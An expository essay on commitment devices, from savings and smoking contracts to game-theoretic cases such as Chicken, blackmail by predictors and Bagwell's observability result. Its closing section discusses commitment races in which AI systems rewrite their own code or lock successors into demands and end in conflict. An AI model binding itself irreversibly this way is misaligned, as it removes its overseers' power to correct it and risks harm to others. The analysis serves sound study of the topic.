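The result also assumes a limit to how urgent a need can be. Under the Pareto, a standard distribution with no such limit, the planner should leave the saver entirely free if very urgent needs are common enough, and otherwise fix one amount for every case. How often very urgent needs arise, and how urgent they get, can therefore matter more than how impatient the saver is.

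A saver can commit to a minimum level of savings by putting part of her money into an asset she cannot sell until later. Governments make a similar choice when they adopt spending caps. Halac and Yared study a present-biased government whose economic shocks persist from one period to the next, whereas Amador and colleagues treat shocks in different periods as independent.

### Escape clauses

An account with an early-withdrawal fee lets the saver take her money out if she pays. On the evening of the feast, she values the feast at 100 and the school fees at 91, so any withdrawal fee above 9 will stop her. Suppose the withdrawal fee is 10 and the chance of a hospital bill is 10 per cent. If the bill comes, she pays the fee and loses 10 instead of 200. The expected value of this account is 0.6 × 30 − 0.1 × 10 = 17, compared with −2 for the strict lock.

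Lowering the fee further would make the commitment fail. If it were 5, she would pay it and go to the feast. She would lose 5 whenever either the feast or the hospital bill came up, and the account would cost her 3.5 on average. Setting the fee too high is a much smaller mistake, because she pays it only in an emergency, and at 15 the account is still worth 16.5.

She also has to choose the fee before she knows how tempted she will be. John's model describes people who know they are present-biased but underestimate by how much. If the saver believes her $\beta$ is 0.75, she will think a fee of 3 is enough. She will expect to gain 17.7 from the account but will lose 2.1. If she believes it is 0.71, which is nearly correct, she will choose a fee of about 8 and lose over 5, because she still goes to the feast and pays the larger fee. A saver who correctly predicts her later choices avoids this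 mistake, and will refuse the contract if a fee large enough to work is too expensive given the risk of an emergency.

If the fee goes to a stranger, it is pure waste from the saver's point of view. Amador and colleagues claimed that the best arrangement never requires such waste when there are only two possible levels of need, or for the most urgent needs when there are many levels. Ambrus and Egorov showed in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* that both claims were wrong.

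The other kind of escape clause requires a reason, such as a medical emergency, and costs nothing to use. The saver may, however, pass off a feast as an emergency. If she can do this with a fraction $e$ of her temptations, the account is worth $18(1 - e)$. When the chance of a hospital bill is 5 per cent, that is better than the strict lock as long as $e$ is below 5/9. A bank should be able to keep $e$ below that level by asking for a doctor's letter.

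John's accounts had such a clause. Clients could leave without penalty after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a natural disaster or a move out of the bank's area. Nobody used it in the six months of the study, although 45 per cent of the people surveyed reported an emergency. Those with a serious illness in the family were also more likely to default. The clause was evidently not too easy to abuse, but it may have been too hard to use, or clients may have forgotten it.

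### Waiting before binding

The saver can also wait for news, as Ulysses did when he phoned the bar. Suppose she does not yet know whether a relative's illness is serious, and both possibilities are equally likely. The chance of a hospital bill is 18 per cent if the illness is serious and 2 per cent if it is not, which averages 10 per cent. Locking the money up now loses 2 on average. If she waits for the diagnosis, she can lock the money up when the news is good, which gains 14, and leave it free when the news is bad, which gains nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 7 on average.

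Economists call this option value, and it arises because binding is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher made the argument in 1974 about developing wild land, and Dixit and Pindyck applied it to firms' investments in 1994. The option has value only if the news could change the decision. If the two possible chances were 2 and 8 per cent, the saver would lock up her money either way, so she would gain nothing by waiting.

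If someone with present bias waits to bind herself, the temptation may come before she has recognized the bias. She may also no longer want to bind herself when the day arrives. John allowed a week between signing the contract and paying the first deposit, partly so that people could choose while the cost was still in the future. Of the 159 people who signed up to save by instalments, 45 never paid the deposit. Some may have realized the contract was bad for them, and others may have given in to the bias it was meant to control.

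### What happened in the trials

Several field experiments have tested such contracts. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a Philippine bank. A month later they offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount she had chosen. Gine, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account. The smokers paid money into it for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the rest lost it to charity.

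John's experiment, also in the Philippines, began with 913 people in low-income areas, nearly all of them women. Those who took part in the next stage drew up a plan to save for something such as school fees or house repairs. Half the sample could then make the plan binding. Those who did agreed to pay in a fixed sum every week or fortnight, and if they fell three payments behind, the bank would close the account and send a fee they had chosen to charity. A quarter could open the kind of account that Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and the rest had no contract.

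In the most recent of these trials, *Put a Bet on It*, Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues (2023) divided 1,629 gym members in Stockholm into three groups. The first had no contract. The second could sign a contract to visit the gym a certain number of times a month. The third could sign the same contract and then stake their own money on keeping it, with any forfeited money going to charity.

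| Trial | Took the contract | Succeeded | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashraf and colleagues: blocked withdrawals | 28% | 6 of the 62 with a target amount reached it within a year | Savings stay frozen |
| Gine and colleagues: smoking | 11% | 34% of takers passed the test | 277 pesos on average |
| John: instalments | 27% | 45% of takers | 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage |
| John: blocked withdrawals | 42% | 5 of 92 takers saved their target amount | Savings stay frozen for those with a target amount |
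| Spika and colleagues: gym, stakes offered | Over 82% signed; 41% added money | About 20% of those offered stakes met their goal | The stake |

All the contracts worked on average. John reports that Ashraf and colleagues raised savings by 81 per cent, although half their clients deposited nothing after opening the account. In John's own trial, people with no contract saved 27 pesos at the bank by their target date. Offering blocked withdrawals added 148 pesos, and offering instalments added 429. In Stockholm, offering a contract with stakes raised gym visits by 21 per cent. The plain contract raised them by 8 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. The gains were largest among people who exercised least at the start.

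A contract can be a good bet even if most people who sign it fail. In the smoking trial, the offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by 3 percentage points, though only 11 per cent accepted it. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, about 27 in every 100 who accepted quit because of the contract. In the same 100, 66 failed and lost about 18,300 pesos between them. That comes to about 680 pesos for each extra person who quit, which seems cheap for giving up smoking.

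The money may not explain the whole effect. According to J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a research network's summary of the trial, some clients also had frequent visits from deposit collectors, and nobody knows how much of the effect was due to those visits. The average effect is also a poor guide to any one smoker's chance of quitting, and a smoker with almost no chance made a bad bet even if the bet was good for the group as a whole.

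### Bad luck or bad judgement

John's savers raise this problem directly, because 63 of the 114 who took the instalment contract defaulted. Of these, 35 stopped paying immediately after the opening deposit, whereas defaults by sensible people hit by emergencies would have been spread over the life of the contracts. Those 35 were 31 per cent of all the clients, while the rate of emergencies in the survey was about 3 per cent a week. A tropical storm struck the region in December, but 41 accounts were already in default by then.

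John is right to conclude that many clients misjudged the contract. Some people may be much more prone to emergencies than others and so drop out first, but even the unluckiest person in the survey had only about one emergency every five weeks, and those with a history of emergencies were no less likely to sign up. Clients' later choices also fit this conclusion, since 71 per cent of those who defaulted declined to order the account again, compared with 35 per cent of those who succeeded.

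Their mistake is harder to identify. John thinks they knew they were impatient but underestimated how much, and so chose fees too low to hold them to their plans. Four in five chose the lowest fee the bank allowed. To test the idea, she asked people to choose between 200 pesos now and various sums in a month, then repeated the choices with both payments delayed by a month. She classed people as present-biased if they demanded more for waiting when the wait began immediately. She also asked how they would ideally spread ten free restaurant dinners over two years, and how many they would be tempted to use in the first year. A large gap between the two answers for that year suggests that a person knows they are easily tempted.

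Among people with present bias, those who reported more temptation were less likely to take the contract, but those who did take it chose higher fees. Present-biased people who reported little temptation were the most likely to sign up and then default. John's model predicts this pattern, which means that a person's willingness to sign can indicate that she underestimates the problem.

But the measurements behind this are weak. On the money questions, 17 per cent of people appeared present-biased and 19 per cent appeared to have the opposite bias, which suggests a good deal of noise. Another 36 per cent took the earlier payment every time, so the questions could not show whether their impatience changed with the date. Only 22 per cent of the defaulters, or about 14 people, counted as present-biased. Critics also doubt that choices about money reveal how people feel about consumption, since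 someone can take cash today and spend it later. John replies that poor households tend to spend money soon after receiving it, and that her test probably missed many people with present bias.

Other mistakes could have produced the same defaults. Clients with little say over the household budget defaulted more often, perhaps because they found out only after signing that their families objected to the weekly payments. Overestimating future income is a poor explanation of the defaults. People who took the contract overestimated their income by more than those who refused it, but the overestimates did not differ between clients who defaulted and those who succeeded.

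Carrera, Royer and colleagues cast more doubt on the idea that people sign commitment contracts because they understand themselves in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2021). They offered gym members contracts that rewarded frequent visits and others that rewarded staying away. About half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often. Nobody has reason to commit to both, so many of these choices must have been confused or careless. Giving people information that made them more aware of their bias reduced demand for the contracts. In 2024, Brodeur checked the analysis and confirmed the main results, but did not repeat the experiment with new people.

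In the Stockholm trial, members who scored low on a questionnaire about self-control were more likely to sign a contract and to add stakes, so they seem to have had some awareness of the problem. But the contracts helped them no more than they helped other members, and Spika and colleagues found no meaningful link between signing and present bias as measured by choices about money. They also report that some earlier trials found that people with inconsistent preferences want commitment more, while others found that they want it less.

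There is also a dispute about what counts as losing. About four in five people in the Stockholm group that could add stakes missed their goal, yet the group went to the gym more. Someone who forfeits money after a month of extra exercise may still come out ahead. This is harder to believe of the 63 defaulters in John's study, since 31 of them lost everything they had paid into the account. But the 63 lost only 11,370 pesos in total. The 51 people who succeeded could have covered that with 223 pesos each, or about 8 per cent of the average sum they had set out to save. The offer may well have done more good than harm overall while hurting most of the people who accepted it.

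Better contracts could improve these odds. John's table of earlier trials shows that data-entry workers who agreed to lose half their day's pay if they missed a target met it 97 per cent of the time. The stakes were large and the workers had set themselves modest targets. People who bet on losing weight won only 20 per cent of the time. A bank could also impose a higher minimum fee, but in John's model this can backfire. A minimum of 10 protects the saver who would have chosen a fee of 3, because it is enough to keep her from the feast. If the minimum is 5, she still signs, goes to the feast and loses 5 instead of 3.

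## Commitments that change what others do

A commitment aimed at other people can change the odds of the situation it covers. Once they know what the agent will do in that situation, they may avoid creating it or deliberately create it. A shopkeeper known to prosecute every thief, for example, deters some people from stealing. A lock on a savings account, by contrast, does not change the chance of a feast or a hospital bill.

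A union that threatens a costly strike, hoping never to call it, is making a bet of this kind. Suppose the strike would cost each member $2,000 and the pay rise the union wants is worth $500 to each. By the break-even rule, the threat is worth making if its chance of success is above 2,000/2,500, or 80 per cent. At 95 per cent, the threat is worth $375 to each member on average.

A successful threat doesn't have to be carried out, so it leaves little trace. Anyone who judged the union by the strikes it had called would see only the threats that failed. Schelling observed that promises work the other way round, because the person who makes a promise bears the burden of carrying it out when it succeeds.

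### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case in which a traveller's life depends on whether she can make a promise. Her car has broken down in the desert and she will soon die of thirst. A driver stops and offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. She has no money with her, and once they are in the city he cannot make her pay.

Parfit stipulated that the traveller is unable to lie. In *Precommitments*, the driver is an expert at reading faces, and in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, an online essay, he is a near-perfect predictor. In each version, the traveller has already been saved by the time she reaches the cash machine, so paying can do nothing more for her. If she is selfish and leaves the decision until then, she will keep her money. The driver can tell this in the desert, so he leaves her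 there.

Let the driver judge correctly with probability *a* whether she would pay, and let her life be worth $1 million to her. If she has committed herself to paying, he rescues her with probability *a* and she ends up with $999,000. If she would refuse, he rescues her only by mistake, with probability 1 − *a*, and she keeps the full million. Committing is better when

$$999{,}000\,a>1{,}000{,}000\,(1-a)$$

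which means when *a* is above about 50.03 per cent. If he is right 99 per cent of the time, committing is worth about $989,000 and staying free is worth $10,000.

The simple break-even rule gives the same answer if the uncertain event is whether the driver reads her correctly, since the chance of that does not depend on what she has committed to. If he reads her correctly, the commitment saves her life for $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If he misreads her, the commitment kills her, because he leaves her behind when he would have rescued her had she not committed to pay. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so he has to be right only slightly more than half the time. At a higher price he would have to be right more often, for example two-thirds of the time at $500,000.

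Most real drivers would probably pass the easier test. *Precommitments* borrows the philosopher David Gauthier's description of people as translucent, meaning that others can tell whether they are disposed to cooperate, "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork".

One reader of that essay objected that the traveller needs no commitment if she values her honesty at more than $1,000, because she will then want to pay. The author replied that putting a price on honesty makes it one more number in a calculation that never stops. The reader is right about the case as described, but if the driver asked for $1,500, valuing her honesty at $1,001 would not help the traveller, while a commitment to keep her word at any price she had accepted would.

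### Blackmail by a predictor

The essay on commitment theory also describes a blackmailer who is a near-perfect predictor. He knows something embarrassing about the agent and threatens to publish it unless the agent pays him $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he threatens only people he expects to pay. According to the essay, everyone agrees that the agent should bind itself in advance not to pay, if it can, because the blackmailer will then not threaten it.

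That is good advice if the predictor is near-perfect, but the commitment is dangerous if the predictor is less accurate. Suppose that publication would be as bad for the agent as losing $500, and that the blackmailer always publishes if he is refused. If he reads the agent correctly, the commitment saves the agent the $100 it would have paid. If he misreads it, he threatens an agent that is bound to refuse, and it loses $500, whereas an agent that would have paid would not have been threatened. The commitment is therefore worthwhile only if he is right more than 500/600, or 83 per cent, of the time.

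The driver could be much less accurate than the blackmailer because the hitchhiker's life was at stake whether he read her rightly or wrongly. By committing to refuse, the blackmailer's victim can save only the price of silence but risks having the secret published. If publication were as bad as losing $10,000 and the demand were still $100, the blackmailer would have to be right 99 per cent of the time for the commitment to be worthwhile. Refusing a greedier blackmailer is easier to justify, since 53 per cent would be enough if he demanded $9,000 for the same secret.

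A blackmailer who sends the same threatening email to a million addresses has no reason to predict who will pay, so a commitment to refuse does not deter him. If a fraction *c* of blackmailers threaten everyone and the rest are perfect predictors, an agent that pays loses $100 every time, while an agent bound to refuse loses $500 with probability *c*. With the $500 secret, the agent should commit only if *c* is below 20 per cent. A blackmailer who has not yet learned of the agent's commitment might also bind himself to publish, in which case the order of the two commitments matters.

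The traveller wants a reputation for paying, and the blackmailer's victim wants one for refusing. The driver's offer leaves the traveller better off than if they had never met, while the blackmailer's threat leaves his victim worse off. An agent can therefore gain both reputations by committing to pay in the first kind of case and refuse in the second, provided that other people can tell that it draws this distinction.

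### Chicken with one committed driver

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Suppose winning is worth 0, swerving −1 and crashing −10. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin analyse a version in which Alice faces an opponent who predicts her perfectly. He moves first, and she sees his move before choosing hers.

Her policy is what she will do if he swerves and what she will do if he drives on. If she would swerve when he drives on, he drives on and she gets −1, but if she would drive on regardless, he swerves and she gets 0. She wins even though he moves first, because he responds to what he knows of her policy. A driver whose opponent cannot predict her can get the same result by visibly throwing her steering wheel out of the window.

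This fails against an opponent who never yields, perhaps because he is drunk or enraged or has thrown out his own wheel. If the probability of meeting such an opponent is $c$, a driver committed to going straight expects $-10c$, and one who would swerve gets −1. She should therefore commit only if $c$ is below 1/10. This threshold is the loss from yielding divided by the loss from a crash, so if a crash were ten times worse, it would fall to 1/100. The rule also assumes that she has considered the possibility of such an opponent.

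An ordinary opponent may also fail to notice what she has done. Suppose he notices with probability $q$ and otherwise drives on. She avoids a crash only if he is willing to yield and has noticed, which happens with probability $(1-c)q$. Committing is better than yielding when

$$-10\,[1-(1-c)q]>-1$$

or when $(1-c)q$ is above 0.9. The break-even rule gives the same figure, since a commitment that works saves her 1 and one that fails costs her 9 more than yielding would have. If there are no stubborn opponents, at least nine in ten must notice. If one opponent in twenty is stubborn, nearly 95 per cent of the rest must notice. If one in ten is stubborn, she should not commit even if everyone is certain to notice.

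If half of the opponents who have noticed nothing would lose their nerve, rather than all of them driving on as assumed so far, the chance of a crash is halved. What a driver loses by staying free is also halved, because a free driver then has to yield only half the time. If no opponent is stubborn, the commitment therefore still breaks even when 90 per cent notice it.

### Seen, believed and hard to revoke

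*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) summarizes Schelling's work on commitment and lists two conditions for commitment to give a strategic advantage. The commitment must be irreversible, and the agent must be able to communicate it reliably to the rival. For communication to be reliable, the rival must both see the commitment and believe it. A driver who throws out her steering wheel in full view may still not be believed if she is known to carry a spare.

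These risks compound. If 95 per cent of opponents see the driver throw away the steering wheel and 95 per cent of those take it seriously, the commitment works on just over 90 per cent of opponents. That is barely enough, and it falls short if one opponent in a hundred is also stubborn.

The opponent does not need to be certain of the commitment to take it seriously. If he has the same payoffs as the driver, he loses 1 by yielding and 10 by driving on if her wheel is really gone. He should therefore yield if he thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is. The severity of a crash, which makes committing risky for her, is also why a doubtful commitment can persuade him.

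A revocable commitment is weaker, but it does less harm if it fails. If the opponent knows about the spare wheel and drives on, she can fit it and swerve, and she is no worse off than if she had never tried. The worst commitment is one that is irrevocable but looks revocable, because then he drives on and she cannot swerve. A bluffer has the opposite, a spare wheel that nobody knows about. She wins if she is believed and loses only 1 if she is not. But bluffing makes other people's commitments less credible, and once opponents know that more than nine in ten discarded wheels are fakes, they will stop yielding to any of them.

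Credibility also depends on who makes the commitment. *Precommitments* points out that children and complete outsiders have trouble finding business partners. They have no track record, and they suffer less from breaking a contract than an established member of society would. Courts and central banks are easier to rely on because they behave more predictably than any one person, although they too are run by people who can change their minds.

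### Bagwell's result

We have so far assumed that an opponent who sees the commitment sees it correctly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a small amount of noise in what the opponent sees eliminates the first mover's advantage.

A game that Huck and Müller used in an experiment shows why. It imitates a market with two firms. The leader chooses high or normal output, and the follower chooses low or normal output. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

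| | Follower: low | Follower: normal |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: high | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader: normal | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with normal output whatever the follower does. The follower expects this and also chooses normal output, so the leader gets 3.20. If the follower can see the leader's choice first, the leader chooses high output, and the follower's best reply is low output. The leader then gets 4.80, a gain of 1.60 from being able to commit.

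Now suppose that the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, and that the signal is wrong 1% of the time. If she is sure that the leader has chosen high output, she will dismiss a signal of normal output as an error and choose low output anyway. But then the leader can earn 6.40 by choosing normal output, so her certainty is unjustified. If she is sure instead that he has chosen normal output, she will dismiss a signal of high output, and he has no reason to choose high output. The only equilibrium without randomization (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone) therefore has the leader choosing normal output. He gets 3.20, the same as if he had not moved first.

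Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomize. In one such equilibrium of this game, the leader chooses high output 99 per cent of the time. The follower chooses low output whenever the signal is high, and about 49 per cent of the time when it is normal. A normal signal is as likely to be wrong as right, so she does equally well with either reply. Her replies make the leader indifferent too, so he gains nothing by choosing normal output more often. He gets about 4.78, almost as much as with perfect observation. Even if the signal is wrong one time in ten, the corresponding equilibrium gives him 4.60. Van Damme and Hurkens also argue for a theory of how players settle on one of several equilibria, and it selects this one. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly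 Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to larger groups. They found that, apart from games with special coincidences in their payoffs, players can still come close to at least one of the outcomes possible with perfect observation when the noise is small.

Another reply does not rely on randomizing. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment*, point out that Bagwell's follower is certain about what the leader will do. Real followers are less certain, since a leader may be irrational or have unusual preferences. If 2 per cent of leaders in the game above always chose normal output out of caution, a normal signal would be more likely to be true than false, so the follower would do well to act on it. Every other leader would then do best to choose high output, earning about 4.77 instead of 3.23.

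The same disagreement arises when the follower can see the leader's move perfectly but has to pay to look. If she is already sure what the leader has done, she won't pay anything to check, and a leader who knows this has no reason to commit. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that a small cost of looking destroys the value of commitment in many standard games, but that the value returns if the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential contests when the precision of observation is endogenous*, found that a leader can keep the full value of commitment when the follower chooses how much to spend on a clearer signal, though again in an equilibrium that involves randomizing.

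Bagwell's proof is valid, but it depends on a follower who trusts her forecast of the leader's move over what she observes. A substantial chance that she sees nothing is a more serious problem. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's main example, a leader gets 7 by committing and 6 in ordinary simultaneous play, and the follower sees his choice with probability *p*. If she sees nothing, she has to guess, and a leader whom she expects to commit is tempted not to, because he would get 10 when she did not see him and 6 when she did. Commitment is an equilibrium without randomizing only if 6*p* + 10(1 − *p*) is at most 7, so *p* must be at least 3/4. The driver in Chicken needs to be seen to avoid a crash, whereas this leader needs to be seen often enough that he does not gain by abandoning his commitment.

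### What players do in the laboratory

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's prediction on economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each leader wrote his choice on a sticker and put it inside an envelope. He then drew one of a hundred numbered chips to determine whether the signal on the outside would be right. The follower had to choose before opening the envelope. Players kept the same role but had a new partner in every round.

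| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders choosing high output in the first round | In the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction has some support in the first round, when many leaders facing 10 per cent noise did not try to use their advantage. With practice, most of them did. Followers tended to take the signal at face value, which made high output profitable. Bagwell's reasoning implies that followers should ignore the signal and always choose normal output, but they chose it after only 16 of 212 high signals. Huck and Müller think play without noise did not improve because players understood that game after two rounds, and some then got bored and tried other moves.

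The groups were small, and normal signals became too rare to tell whether followers randomized as van Damme and Hurkens predict. The experiment is better evidence against Bagwell's prediction than for theirs.

It also gives a rough idea of how common stubborn opponents are. In the sessions without noise, followers who had seen the leader choose high output still chose normal output 10.4 per cent of the time, although this cut their own payoff from 2.40 to 0.80. Huck and Müller thought that two of these followers were punishing leaders for taking the better share. Committing was still a good bet, because in this game it beats normal output as long as fewer than half of followers are stubborn. The same rate in Chicken would be just high enough to make committing a mistake, but the rate would probably be lower there, since punishing the other driver means crashing.

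Müller, Spiegel and Güth (2002), in *Noisy leadership*, ran experiments in which followers saw the leader's output either perfectly or not at all. As the theory predicts, leaders gained more when their output was more likely to be seen. But they did not fully use their advantage, and followers who saw the leader's output tended to produce slightly more than was best for them.

### Why the leader cannot lose in the standard game

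In the standard theory, being able to commit is never a disadvantage. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) start with a game in which two players choose at the same time, then let one of them, the leader, commit to a strategy first. The other player then chooses a best reply. The leader's strategy can be mixed, meaning that it assigns probabilities to several actions. Von Stengel and Zamir prove that the leader does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the original game.

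The main idea is simple. Let $x^*$ and $y^*$ be the two players' strategies in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, let $b(x)$ be the follower's best reply to $x$, and let $u_L$ be the leader's payoff. The leader can always commit to $x^*$. Since $y^*$ is a best reply to it, he gets what he would have got anyway, and he may be able to find something better:

$$\max_x u_L(x,b(x))\ \ge\ u_L(x^*,y^*)$$

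This assumes the follower has only one best reply. If she has several, the leader's payoff depends on which she picks. Von Stengel and Zamir show that the possible payoffs form a range that is still at least as good for him.

The guarantee also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately advises each player what to do and neither gains by disobeying. Any advice the follower receives is a best reply to the probabilities of the leader's actions given that advice. The leader can pick the follower's advice that gives the leader the highest expected payoff, and commit to playing his actions with the corresponding probabilities. This gives him at least his average payoff under the mediator.

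Being able to commit to a mixture is essential. If a footballer commits to shooting every penalty to the left, the goalkeeper will cover that side. If he commits to tossing a coin each time, he does as well as he would have without committing. Sometimes a mixture is better than any definite action. In Huck and Müller's game, the follower prefers low output as long as the chance that the leader chooses high output is above one half. A leader who commits to high output with a probability just above one half gets almost 5.60 on average, compared with 4.80 if he commits to high output for certain. For this to work, the follower must be able to check the odds but not see the result of the draw.

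The guarantee applies only to the leader's best strategy, and only if the follower sees it and chooses a best reply. The driver who misreads an honest traveller, the blackmailer who threatens a refuser by mistake and the motorist who does not notice the missing wheel all fail to see the strategy. The opponent who never yields sees it but does not choose a best reply. The blackmailer who threatens everyone does not choose one either, at least if he loses anything by making the threat.

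Von Stengel and Zamir also compare the leader with a player who has to choose without seeing the other's move. Such a player gives up nothing by fixing his choice early. But a driver in Chicken who keeps her wheel can see that her opponent is still coming and swerve in time, and she loses that chance when she throws the wheel out. If she could commit to any policy, including swerving whenever he drove on, her worst payoff would again be −1. Throwing out the wheel commits her only to driving straight, which is the wrong choice if too many opponents are stubborn.

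A restricted choice of commitments can hurt the leader even when the follower plays perfectly. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* considers leaders who can commit only to certain sets of actions, such as "somewhere between 10 and 20 units". If the sets are consecutive ranges that do not overlap, the leader's payoff falls between the payoffs from simultaneous play and full commitment. With other collections of sets, the leader may get less than the worst payoff from simultaneous play.

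Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, report that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. One difficulty is that two followers respond to each other as well as to the leader. If the leader's commitment changes how they respond to each other, they may settle on a pair of replies that is worse for him than any he faced before.

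## When both sides commit

A driver in Chicken who throws out her steering wheel wins if the other driver still has his. When both can do this, each wants to do it first, and if they do it at the same time, they crash. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race, a contest in which each party gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. His main case is advanced AI systems that can bind themselves by rewriting their own code, but most of the argument applies to anyone with a reliable commitment device.

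The argument starts from agents who judge every act by its expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they expect this to invite many more threats. Whoever commits first can therefore control much of what the other agent does.

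Which party commits "first" depends on how much each knows about the other when it commits, not on the time. If someone binds himself on Tuesday without having heard of a rival's commitment on Monday, that commitment doesn't influence him, so the rival gained nothing by being early. Even working out what a rival has probably done can put a party at a disadvantage, because it may give that party a reason to give in. Each party is therefore under pressure to bind itself before it understands the situation well.

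Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking most of a growing pot or passing it to the other. Both would gain by letting the pot grow, but each does best by taking it just before the other would, so the first player, working backwards from the last turn, concludes that she should take it at once. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily had no way to make the threat binding.

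### Two drivers who can both commit

Let winning be worth 0, swerving alone −1 and crashing −10, as before. If neither driver commits, suppose they are equally likely to be the one who swerves, so that each gets −0.5 on average. Let $p$ be the probability that the other driver commits, and suppose that neither can see what the other has done until it is too late. Committing is better than staying free when

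$$-10p>-p-0.5(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is below 1/19, or about 5.3 per cent. The break-even rule gives the same answer. Committing gains 0.5 if the other driver stays free and loses 9 if he does not, so he must be at least 94.7 per cent likely to stay free.

The game has two equilibria in which one driver commits and the other does not, but the drivers have no way to tell from the game which one to expect. If they both follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to commit with probability 1/19. They then crash once in 361 games on average, and each gets an average of −0.526, slightly worse than the −0.5 they would get if neither could commit. When only one driver commits, that driver gains half a point and the other loses half a point, so the overall loss comes entirely from crashes.

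This mild result depends on each driver having the right beliefs about the other. Suppose both think there is a 2 per cent chance that the other will commit. Each then expects −0.2 from committing and −0.51 from staying free, so both commit and are certain to crash. Each driver made a good bet given their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong because the other was certain to commit. The same happens whenever both drivers put the chance below 5.3 per cent.

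Suppose that each driver either races or waits. A driver who races throws out his steering wheel as soon as possible, unless he sees that the other has already done so. A driver who waits looks to see what the other does. If both race, each is equally likely to be first. The slower driver may see the other's wheel go out of the window in time to keep his own, but with probability $d$ he sees this too late and they crash.

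| Payoff to the first-named driver | Other driver races | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| She races | −0.5 − 9.5*d* | 0 |
| She waits | −1 | −0.5 |

If $d$ is below 1/19, racing is better whatever the other driver does. When $d$ is 4 per cent, both race and get −0.88 each, although they would have got −0.5 each if both had waited. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. If $d$ is above 1/19, waiting is better against a driver who is certain to race, and the game becomes another version of Chicken.

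### Demands that cannot both be met

In bargaining, people usually commit to demanding a particular share. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026, gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. If either needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before finding out that the other has too.

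Suppose that they split the resource equally if neither commits, and that both get nothing if their demands clash. Against a rival who commits to 60 per cent with probability $p$, an AI should make the same commitment only if $p$ is below 1/5. One might expect greedier demands to be riskier, but if both sides are considering the same demand of $D$ per cent, the limit is

$$p<\frac{D-50}{50}$$

If both sides are considering a demand for 80 per cent, committing is worthwhile as long as the rival is less than 60 per cent likely to commit. If the demand is for everything, committing is never worse than staying free. A side that gives in to a greedy rival gets so little that it doesn't lose much by matching his demand instead.

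Economists have used mutual commitment to model why negotiations fail. In Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), each bargainer decides whether to announce a demand before she knows how much she would lose by backing down. If both announce incompatible demands and then find that they would lose too much by backing down, there is no deal. Rational bargainers may take this risk even though both know that an agreement is available.

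Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reached a bleaker result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*. In their model, trying to commit slightly lowers a bargainer's payoff and works with probability $q$. If $q$ is below 1, repeatedly ruling out any strategy that does worse than another, whatever the other side does, leaves only one outcome. Both bargainers try to commit, and they end in conflict with probability $q^2$. This is because a bargainer who faces a demand for everything gets nothing if the other's commitment holds, whether or not she commits too. If that commitment fails and her own holds, she can take everything.

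If the bargainers split the total equally when both attempts to commit fail, each can expect 37.5 per cent of it when commitments hold half the time, but only 9.5 per cent when they hold nine times in ten. More reliable commitment devices therefore make both bargainers poorer. If commitments never fail, there are three possible outcomes: one side takes everything, the other side takes everything, or conflict is very likely. The model assumes that an uncommitted bargainer will accept almost nothing. Demanding everything would be much less attractive if people were known to reject insulting offers.

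Agents who commit only to being fair can also clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to ask for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, while the other judges by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

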